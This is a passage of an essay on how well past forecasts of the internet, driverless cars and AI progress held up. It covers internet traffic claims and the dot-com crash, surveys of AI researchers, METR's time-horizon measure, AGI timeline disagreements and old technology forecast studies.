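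The claim that internet traffic was doubling every few months had been true in 1995 and 1996. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, put traffic on the main American networks at 16.3 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month in December 1994 and about 1,500 in December 1996, which means it doubled roughly every 110 days. Before and after those two years, traffic roughly doubled each year.

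Simple trend extrapolation therefore gave wildly different answers depending on which years a forecaster used.

| Traffic in December 2000 | Terabytes a month |
|---|---|
| Doubling every year from December 1994, as in 1990–94 | About 1,000 |
| Doubling every 100 days from December 1996 | About 37 million |
| Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate of actual traffic | 20,000 to 35,000 |

A careful forecaster at the end of 1994 would have underestimated internet traffic by a factor of 20 or more, because she could not have known about the coming jump. Someone who believed the Commerce Department's growth claim would have overestimated it by a factor of more than 1,000, but that mistake was easier to avoid. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, every internet user would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock by the end of 2000,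 when most had modems that could carry at most 28,000.

Coffman and Odlyzko published their first estimate of the growth rate of internet traffic in October 1998. Two years later James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, was still telling financial analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months, which he took as proof that the country would run short of optical fiber. Some experts also thought Odlyzko's figure was too low. Larry Roberts, who had managed the building of the Arpanet, estimated that traffic was growing fourfold a year in early 2001 and expected that rate to last until 2008, according to Caslon's *Networks guide*.

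Many engineers knew that the 100-day claim was false. The veterans who answered Odlyzko in 2010 said they had been sure by the late 1990s, because they could see how much traffic other companies exchanged with theirs. They kept quiet in public, some out of loyalty to colleagues and others because claims of explosive growth helped them get funding for new equipment. AT&T's internet division told customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year. When Odlyzko corrected its staff, many seemed disappointed, although his figure meant that AT&T was gaining market share instead of losing it.

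These are memories and may be unreliable. In the same discussion, several participants recalled that Mike O'Dell, the UUNet engineer behind the claim, had spoken of doubling every nine months, but Odlyzko had never seen that figure in any document. He had a transcript from May 2000 in which O'Dell said that the capacity of UUNet's own network was doubling every four months. Odlyzko thinks that UUNet's executives were mostly talking about their own capacity, and that other people repeated the number as if it described all internet traffic.

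### The crash

When Netscape, the maker of the leading web browser, went public in August 1995, investors expected so much of the internet that shares priced at $28 opened at about $70. They were right that the web would become a mass medium, but Microsoft took most of Netscape's market within a few years, and AOL bought the company in 1999.

The Nasdaq index, which included many technology shares, fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Odlyzko thinks the traffic claim may have encouraged the rush into internet companies as well as into fiber. If the internet grew sixteenfold a year, the first company in any new market might become impossible to catch, so almost any price for it could seem justified. But apart from the web itself, most new online products still took about a decade to spread widely.

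Telecoms companies had built for demand that did not exist. Coffman and Odlyzko write that the crash of 2000 came when investors realized how far capacity exceeded traffic. TaoSecurity quotes Odlyzko's estimate that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and another $50 billion elsewhere. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002.

The internet kept growing throughout. Odlyzko estimated in *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* that traffic had reached 40,000 to 70,000 terabytes a month by December 2001, about twice as much as a year earlier. An investor in 1998 who correctly predicted that traffic would double every year could still have lost everything, because capacity was growing faster and the price of carrying data was falling. In 1882, The Economist had made much the same point about electric-light shares.

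Heavy use did not guarantee much revenue either. At the end of 2000, the United States had about 150 million internet users and 100 million mobile phone subscribers, and internet traffic was more than ten times the volume of mobile calls. Yet Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that basic internet service earned less than half as much as mobile phones.

### Was it obvious?

Some kind of home information network was fairly easy to foresee, and Kahn, Licklider and Taylor, and the Institute for the Future all predicted one. Few people expected the Arpanet's descendant to be the network that won. Coffman and Odlyzko, writing in 2001, called its rise to dominance a surprise. Telecoms experts had expected phone calls and then video to fill data networks, and had invested in picture phones that customers disliked. Coffman and Odlyzko themselves doubted that streaming video would come to dominate internet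 traffic, but it later did. Some later writers still treat the internet as inevitable from the start. STLFinder's *J.C.R. Licklider, the Johnny Appleseed of Computing* describes it as already "just a matter of time" by 1968. Licklider and Taylor were less sure that year, and called the price of transmission "the strongest damper" on their hopes for the near future.

Stoll's essay produces the same reaction on a smaller scale. According to Rare Bird's *Circa 1995*, people who share it online tend to ask how he could have been "so blind to what the rest of us could see so clearly". Gates had not seen it clearly until 1995. Retellings have also made Stoll look worse than he was. TheWrap, an entertainment news site, summarized him as arguing that the internet "was never going to catch on". The Hustle introduces the essay as a prediction that the internet would die after 1996, and quotes a sentence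 about hardware and software "topping out" in the mid-1990s. Neither is in the text of the essay that it reprints. Stoll has admitted that he was wrong, but says he was trying to counter the claim that the internet would solve everyone's problems.

The computer scientist David Reed (2018) blames punditry in *Why the Web Won't Be Nirvana*. He calls Stoll and Metcalfe celebrities and says that practicing engineers were too busy building the supposedly impossible systems to make such predictions. Engineers did know that the 100-day claim was wrong, but the veterans Odlyzko consulted also said that the growth of 1995 and 1996 had come suddenly and that they had not expected it.

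Optimists can judge their own forecasts generously in hindsight too. In 1997 Wired magazine published "The Long Boom", which forecast 25 years of prosperity and freedom and listed ten things that might spoil it. Many readers now think all ten have happened. The critic Dave Karpf, quoted by The Good Men Project, complains that one of the forecast's authors concluded 25 years later that he had been right anyway.

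At least some of the internet's harms could be foreseen, so Sejnowski's view that no one could have imagined its long-run effects is too strong. In 1982 the Institute for the Future warned that home information systems would carry "a stream of information out of the home" about what people liked and did, and it saw new dangers of manipulation for political or economic gain. But these harms were not obvious even to every critic of the internet. In his 1995 book *Silicon Snake Oil*, Stoll told readers that "simple obscurity" and the high cost of finding things out would protect their privacy, as they always had.

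## Forecasts of AI and how they fared

Forecasts about AI are better documented than forecasts about electricity, mobile phones or the internet. Since 2016, researchers have asked hundreds of people what AI would do by specific dates, published the answers and checked them against events. Earlier AI forecasts are mostly promises by individuals, and many of them were far too optimistic.

### Chess and driverless cars

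In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true 29 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Forecasts for driverless cars were also too optimistic. In August 2016 Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

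Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, so a prediction that such cars would work somewhere by 2021 was right. Ford, Lyft and Tesla were wrong about adoption and their own part in it, and Ford gave up on its self-driving venture in 2022. All three companies had something to sell, so their promises are poor evidence of what engineers in general expected.

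### Two surveys of researchers

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. She asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, to mostly different people. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table gives the year by which the median respondent thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

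| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Reached, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | No |
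| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | No |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | No |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | No |

The 2016 group's forecasts looked very accurate in 2023. By Alexander's count, the group had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six, and only Angry Birds fell outside its 90 percent range. The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than its median date and none came later. It had given eight of those nine less than a 10 percent chance of coming so soon.

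AI had already reached some of the nine milestones, including the one for poker, when the 2022 group predicted they were years away. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about one that had already been met. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed, reached five milestones that the group had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than a particular date. A researcher who says "about six years" for anything hard but possible will predict 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the first forecast will look much better than the second, even though the researcher guessed the same way both times. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. That is about halfway between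 the zero years expected if respondents had kept to a fixed date and the six expected if they had always given the same number of years.

Forecasts also depended heavily on wording. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2061. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2138. Respondents in 2022 also poorly predicted the order in which AI would master tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order.

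The 2016 group's record has since worsened too. The group expected AI to prove journal-quality theorems in 2066, but AI systems are doing so in 2026.

Hobbyist and professional forecasters may do better than AI scientists. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points across all questions, but by only 0.88 points on the AI questions. Alexander points out that the AI questions may have been harder.

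### Mathematics, forecast too slowly

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published forecasts from a contest that offered prize money for predicting AI's best scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests. These are the rounded forecasts for June 2022, next to the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics problems | 13% | 50% |
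| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57% | 68% |
| Recognizing actions in short videos | 73% | 75% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70% | 67% |

The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. The best score in 2021 was about 7 percent, and the forecasters expected AI to take until 2025 to solve half the problems, but it took less than a year. The forecast for videos was close, and progress on altered images was slower than expected.

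In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people spent four months making and discussing forecasts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). About half were experts in relevant fields, and the others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. One question was about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and domain experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

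The miss favors the experts, who gave the medal nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, though one such miss does not prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. Their general forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about AI.

The Institute has since set up a standing panel that answers new questions every month. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

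The panel's 60 percent forecast favored the right outcome, so it was not a mistake in itself. But spread evenly over 15 years, it implies a chance of only about 6 percent each year, and the proof came in the first year. The experts may not have assumed a constant chance, but few can have expected a proof so soon.

### The 2050 and 2027 forecasts

Forecasts made in 2026 are still decades apart. In the spring the panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Kokotajlo, was predicting a different event. In November it forecast that AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

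| | AGI (the panel) | Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every mainly non-physical occupation | AI research | Virtually all tasks |
| Standard | Beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks | A company would choose it alone over the world's best researchers without AI | Beats top human experts |
| Conditions | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labor; most panelists agree that it exists | No substantial deliberate slowdown | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
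| Forecast | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 | Likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

Much of the gap between the panel's AGI forecast and the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher comes from how the two are defined. AI research is one occupation, and a company could automate it without having an AI that can run a school or argue a case in court.

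They explain much less of the gap with Top-Expert-Dominating AI. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would also beat a 90th-percentile professional, so on skill alone the AI Futures Project required more and should have given the later date. The panel's other conditions could make its date later, because a company might keep such a system to itself or charge too much for it, and panelists might argue about whether it counted. Those delays could last several years, but more than twenty would be hard to explain.

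The panel's date also sounds earlier than it is, because it assumes that AGI comes before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 percent and, if it happened, gave a 25 percent chance of its happening by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly

0.80 × 0.25 = 20 percent by 2039.

The same rough method gives a 50% chance of AGI by the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project's forecasts do not account for any deliberate slowdown, so their dates are earlier than those of a forecast that does.

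Asking people to predict what a panel will agree on creates its own problems. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after a critic writing as titotal found an error in how it had handled such a question, according to comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. The panel answered in April and May. In early November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was speeding up the research. The AI Futures Project gave that estimate more weight than any other evidence. The rest of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve.

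### Revising a forecast in public

The AI Futures Project has published its changes of mind, so its forecasts are easier to check than most. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Readers who saw only the title could easily have missed the difference.

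In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July. One of the measures, the length of coding tasks that AI could handle, was growing at 1.04 times the pace they had meant to predict but 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Judged by the published curve, which is the record made at the time, they overestimated the growth.

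Their expected dates then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they revised their forecasts sharply. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implied had been less than 4 percent.

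A surprise that large is a reason to doubt the model, including the new version that produced the 2027 forecast. If the group had published only its latest date, outsiders could not have known how badly the previous version had done.

### What METR measures

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

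1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and times those who succeed.
2. An AI model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success, which falls as the human time rises.
4. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

In simplified form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where t is the human time, H the time horizon and β a number for how steeply success falls. When t equals H, the chance is one half. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter.

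A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added new tasks and found the same doubling time, 196 days, over the whole period. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The time horizon of the best public models had risen from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a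 new set of harder tasks.

### A steady trend at a changing speed

If a time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

On a graph where each step up the vertical axis is a doubling, this is a straight line. A shorter doubling time, d, makes the line steeper. The horizon can therefore keep growing exponentially while the doubling time changes.

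One reason for such a change is that AI progress has several inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, capability grows twelvefold. If efficiency then starts growing sixfold a year, capability grows 24-fold. Growth is exponential both before and after the change, but a forecast that extrapolates the old trend will be far too low.

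How much that matters depends on how far ahead the forecast looks.

| Months ahead | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 10 times | 3 |
| 20 | 7 times | 47 times | 6.5 |
| 60 | 380 times | 104,000 times | 270 |

At the slower rate, the 50-minute time horizon METR reported in March 2025 would grow to about 6 hours by November 2026. At the faster rate, it would grow to about 39 hours. The measured 27 hours is closer to the faster projection, although METR used different tasks.

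Forecasters who expected the pace to change have had mixed results. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August 2025 that he had thought an 8-hour time horizon possible by then, but GPT-5 had reached about a quarter of that. He estimated that the doubling time had shortened from a historical 210 days to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, without a very large jump. Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

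In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50 percent horizon at the end of the year. The longest measured at the time was about five hours. Within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. In March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her January forecast. METR used different tasks from the ones she had been forecasting, so the comparison doesn't settle which forecast was better, but the case for the revision looks weaker than it did in March.

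Outside analysts have found the slope of METR's trend more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the way METR estimates human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, which could happen if METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check whether they were.

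Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking about 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. According to Cotra, Anthropic's internal version of the index rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. A company can have stronger models than it has released,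 so a change of pace may appear late in the public index.

### From test scores to consequences

METR gives several reasons why an 8-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and computer security. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which a computer can usually check. An ordinary job depends more on knowing the people and the history of a project, and a program can't check some of its results, such as whether a meeting went well.

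In its November update, METR tried tasks that call for more judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newer models' test designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the models' judgment was improving too.

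The gap between AI performance on tests and at work may be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research tasks. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may come from how each company selects and times its tasks, but the numbers are still good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job that an AI can take over at work.

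Even a model that does well on real work may change society less, or more, than its scores suggest. In a 2025 survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters expected AI to score 88 percent on a test of fixing software errors by the end of the year, and it scored 81. The same forecasters predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue, and a perfect forecast of the test score would not have corrected that error.

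Forecasts of consequences are also harder to grade than forecasts of results anyone can check, such as who won a medal. The Institute's panel used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver on which level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. For 2040, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of level 8, 24 percent of level 9 and 11 percent of level 10, the highest. Their average forecast had risen by only 0.2 of a level in nine months. Whoever grades these forecasts in 2040 will have to decide what would make AI as important as electricity.

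### The exponent that was not 2

Forecasting that AI will solve a hard problem is different from forecasting the solution. The method students learn for multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81, and over the following decades mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.37. The exponent cannot be lower than 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers. Many researchers expected the limit to be exactly 2.

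In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. In November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower one, as Andreas Maier described in an article that month. For matrices with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, the number of steps would be:

| Exponent | Approximate steps |
|---|---|
| 2.37 (best known before) | 170 trillion |
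| 2.25 (the answer) | 32 trillion |
| 2 (what many expected) | 1 trillion |

In 2025 someone could have been certain that AI would soon settle this question and still have been wrong about the result by a factor of about 30. An engineer planning around the answer would have needed a forecast of the result. The constant factors may also make the new method useless for any matrix that people multiply in practice.

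Solutions are not always surprising. Most mathematicians had long believed the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof showed that they were right. The exponent of 9/4 would also have been a surprise if a human had proved it, because it would have contradicted the same expectation.

### Was ChatGPT obvious?

Some people already describe the arrival of today's AI as predictable, as the LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor does. The strongest evidence for this is a paper that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in January 2020. They found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its developers use more computing power, roughly as

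error ∝ C^(−0.05),

where C is the computing power. Ten times as much cuts the error by about 11 percent. The paper is a real forecast from before the event, and OpenAI bet heavily on it.

But no one can tell from an 11 percent lower error whether a model can write a history essay. Steinhardt's forecasters had money at stake and more than a year to study the paper, and they still missed the jump in mathematics. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, hundreds of AI researchers put several of its abilities four or more years away. Some people foresaw that larger models would keep improving, but it wasn't obvious to the field.

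After ChatGPT's release, a writer on LessWrong reviewed his own forecasting mistakes. He had followed AI closely but had not expected a moment when the public would suddenly see where it was heading. He felt he could have predicted this with a little more effort, but added, "Maybe this is hindsight bias". He thought he had missed it because he forecast narrow measures of progress without asking how people would respond to them, and so imagined a world with capable chatbots and no public reaction. He considered it unfair to expect anyone to have foreseen the reaction before GPT-2 in 2019, but believed it had become foreseeable by about the time of GPT-3 in 2020.

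He also advised readers to ask what they were overlooking and would later blame themselves for missing. The exercise is useful if they write down their answers, because feeling later that something was obvious doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

The post claimed that, to the writer's knowledge, no one had described companies gradually releasing more capable AI for profit and connecting it to the internet. Kaj Sotala replied that this had been one of his default scenarios. He quoted a 2015 article he wrote with Roman Yampolskiy, which argued that commercial pressure would lead owners to release AI systems and give them more autonomy. He also distinctly remembered making the argument in online comments, but he could not recall on which site and had no good way to search for them. He admitted that he had not foreseen how companies would release general-purpose models.

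## How the four forecasting records compare

Electricity, mobile phones, the internet and AI all surprised informed people, but in different respects. In the table below, "foreseen" means most of the informed people who left a forecast were broadly right, even if they got the date wrong. "Disputed" means they disagreed and some were right, or the outcome is still open. "Missed" means most were wrong or had little to say.

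| | Electricity | Mobile phones | The internet | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | **Disputed.** Preece ruled out dividing the light months before Edison had a lamp | **Foreseen.** Jett described hand-held radios for millions in 1945, decades too early | **Foreseen.** Licklider, Kahn and others expected a home information network | **Disputed.** Expert dates for AI that outdoes professionals are decades apart |
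| Performance | **Disputed.** Siemens expected long-distance power, and critics doubted it | **Disputed.** AT&T planned for cars, Motorola for pockets | **Disputed.** Metcalfe expected collapse while others claimed traffic doubled every 100 days | **Missed.** Forecasters expected 13 percent on a mathematics test, and AI scored 50 |
| Adoption | **Missed.** Investors in 1882 expected quick profits, but factories took decades to convert | **Missed.** Most published forecasts were far too low | **Disputed.** The Institute for the Future came close, while Stoll mocked online shopping | **Missed.** Robotaxis came late, and AI revenue in 2025 was double the forecast |
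| Consequences | **Missed.** Crocker saw gains in single factories, but the national surge came two decades later | **Missed.** Forecasters wrote about sales and said little about daily life | **Disputed.** Krugman and Henderson disagreed about the economy | **Disputed.** Experts are split over how large the effects will be by 2040 |

Only two of the sixteen cells are marked "foreseen", and both are in the arrival row. People had described a portable telephone and a home information service long before anyone could buy either. They had more trouble predicting how many customers would want them. The internet is a partial exception, because the Institute for the Future was about right on the number of homes but wrong about the product.

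The forecasts were also wrong in both directions. Investors in electric light and companies developing driverless cars expected customers too soon, while mobile-phone analysts expected too few customers, so a forecaster can't correct for past mistakes just by adding or subtracting a few years.

Neither AI nor electricity has a "foreseen" in its column, which counts against the claim that people could see where electricity was heading but cannot see where AI is. The comparison favors the three older technologies because they all succeeded and their records are complete. In 1990, when videotex and picture phones still had supporters, a careful judge would probably have marked the internet's arrival as disputed.

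The verdict on the consequences of mobile phones has the weakest support. Jerry Taylor of MCI foresaw a phone that would follow its owner from city to city, and others may have made good social forecasts that nobody has collected.

### From working system to wide use

The four technologies seem to have spread faster and faster, but how much faster depends on when the count starts.

| Technology | First working system | Wide use | Years | With a later start |
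|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in American factories | Edison's carbon lamp, 1879 | Just over half of factory power, 1919 | 40 | 20, from 1899, when motors supplied under 5 percent |
| Mobile phones in the United States | Hand-held demonstration, 1973 | More than a third of the population, 2000 | 27 | 17, from the first American network in 1983 |
| The internet in the United States | Arpanet, 1969 | 41.5 percent of households, 2000 | 31 | 5, from 1995, when the web became popular |
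| Generative AI | GPT-2, 2019 | About 53 percent adoption, 2025 | 6 | 3, from ChatGPT in 2022 |

Counting AI from the programs of the 1950s gives about seventy years, the longest of the four. The end points also differ, because a factory that ran on electricity had replaced its machinery, whereas a person can count as a user of AI after typing a few questions into a phone they already own. Chatbots spread over networks that earlier generations had spent decades building.

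Even so, AI's later stages have been quick, which leaves forecasters less time to notice and correct their mistakes. An analyst who misjudged chatbots in 2022 had about three years to do so, compared with twenty for one who misjudged factory electrification in 1900.

### Scoring forecasts in bulk

Four famous technologies are a small, nonrandom sample. A few researchers have instead checked every item on long lists of forecasts, including forecasts of inventions that never came.

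The best-known list is the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called "very likely" in 1967, which Krugman cited in his argument against the internet. He judged that about a third had happened. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of experts rated each innovation. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compares forecasts made by different methods and over different periods. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) revisits what writers in the 1990s expected armies to have by 2020.

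| Study | Sample | What counted as a hit | Hit rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 forecasts from 1967 for the year 2000 | An average rating of "good" or better from eight judges | About 45% | Nobody knows how obvious each item looked in 1967 |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | The event came close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | The allowed margin is arbitrary, and the sample leaves out horizons over 20 years |
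| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts from the 1990s for 2020 | The technology was ready for use somewhere in the world, with partial credit | 76% on average | Technologies that nobody predicted do not count against the forecasters |

Most of the gap between 14 and 76 percent probably comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast's length in either direction. If someone in 1996 predicted a new kind of drone for 2020, 24 years ahead, the allowed error would be about seven years, so the drone would have to appear between 2013 and 2027. If it appeared in 2005, the forecast would fail under this rule but pass under Kott and Perconti's, which requires only that the drone existed by 2020.

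Kott and Perconti also dropped statements too vague to judge, which probably raised the forecasters' score. They deleted hedges, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available", which probably lowered it. Their ten judges were all senior scientists employed by the US Army, and one of the five sources was an adventure novel. They published in 2018, two years before the deadline, so a few more forecasts could have come true in time and raised the score.

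### Overconfidence in 1967

A hit rate of 45 percent is respectable for bold predictions 33 years ahead, but it is poor for events described as very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, worked out roughly how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They also published 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". The most favorable odds in that range are 5 to 1, or a probability of

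5 / (5 + 1) = 83 percent.

If the items on the shorter list were less likely than those on the main one, each of the 100 main items should have had a probability above 83 percent, but fewer than half came true. Muehlhauser acknowledges that the wording is ambiguous, but the forecasts would still be overconfident on a milder reading. The judges' lowest-rated forecasts included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Their highest-rated included cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers".

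### Computing does better than other fields

Albright found that about 80 percent of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. He suggested that falling costs and rising capabilities were already visible in 1967, and that forecasters only had to expect these trends to continue. Kott and Perconti found a similar split: forecasts about sensing, communication and other information technologies averaged 87 percent accuracy, while those about weapons, vehicles and armor averaged 65 percent. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain the difference from their data.

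AI is a computing technology, so on this evidence it should be easier to foresee than most inventions. Yet the economist John Kay, looking back at the same 1967 forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), thought electronics was the one field in which a forecaster would have expected too little. He argued that anyone who had projected the recent pace of change in transport, materials and medicine would have expected far too much. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* also treats computers and wireless telephones as exceptions to forecasters' general optimism.

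These findings are compatible, because Albright's judges asked whether an innovation happened. Someone who pictured a mainframe in every large company was right about the business use of computers, even if they never imagined a computer on every desk. Similarly, a forecaster who said in 2021 that AI would pass a hard mathematics test by 2025 would be marked correct if judged only on whether it happened by then, although it happened three years early.

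### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

Forecasts usually get less accurate the further ahead they reach, but it is unclear by how much. Carie Mullins, who had worked on the study by Fye and colleagues, later led a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Her team collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them (Mullins 2018, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*). Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for 10 to 20. Economic forecasts were the least accurate, and methods based on trends were more accurate than expert opinion.

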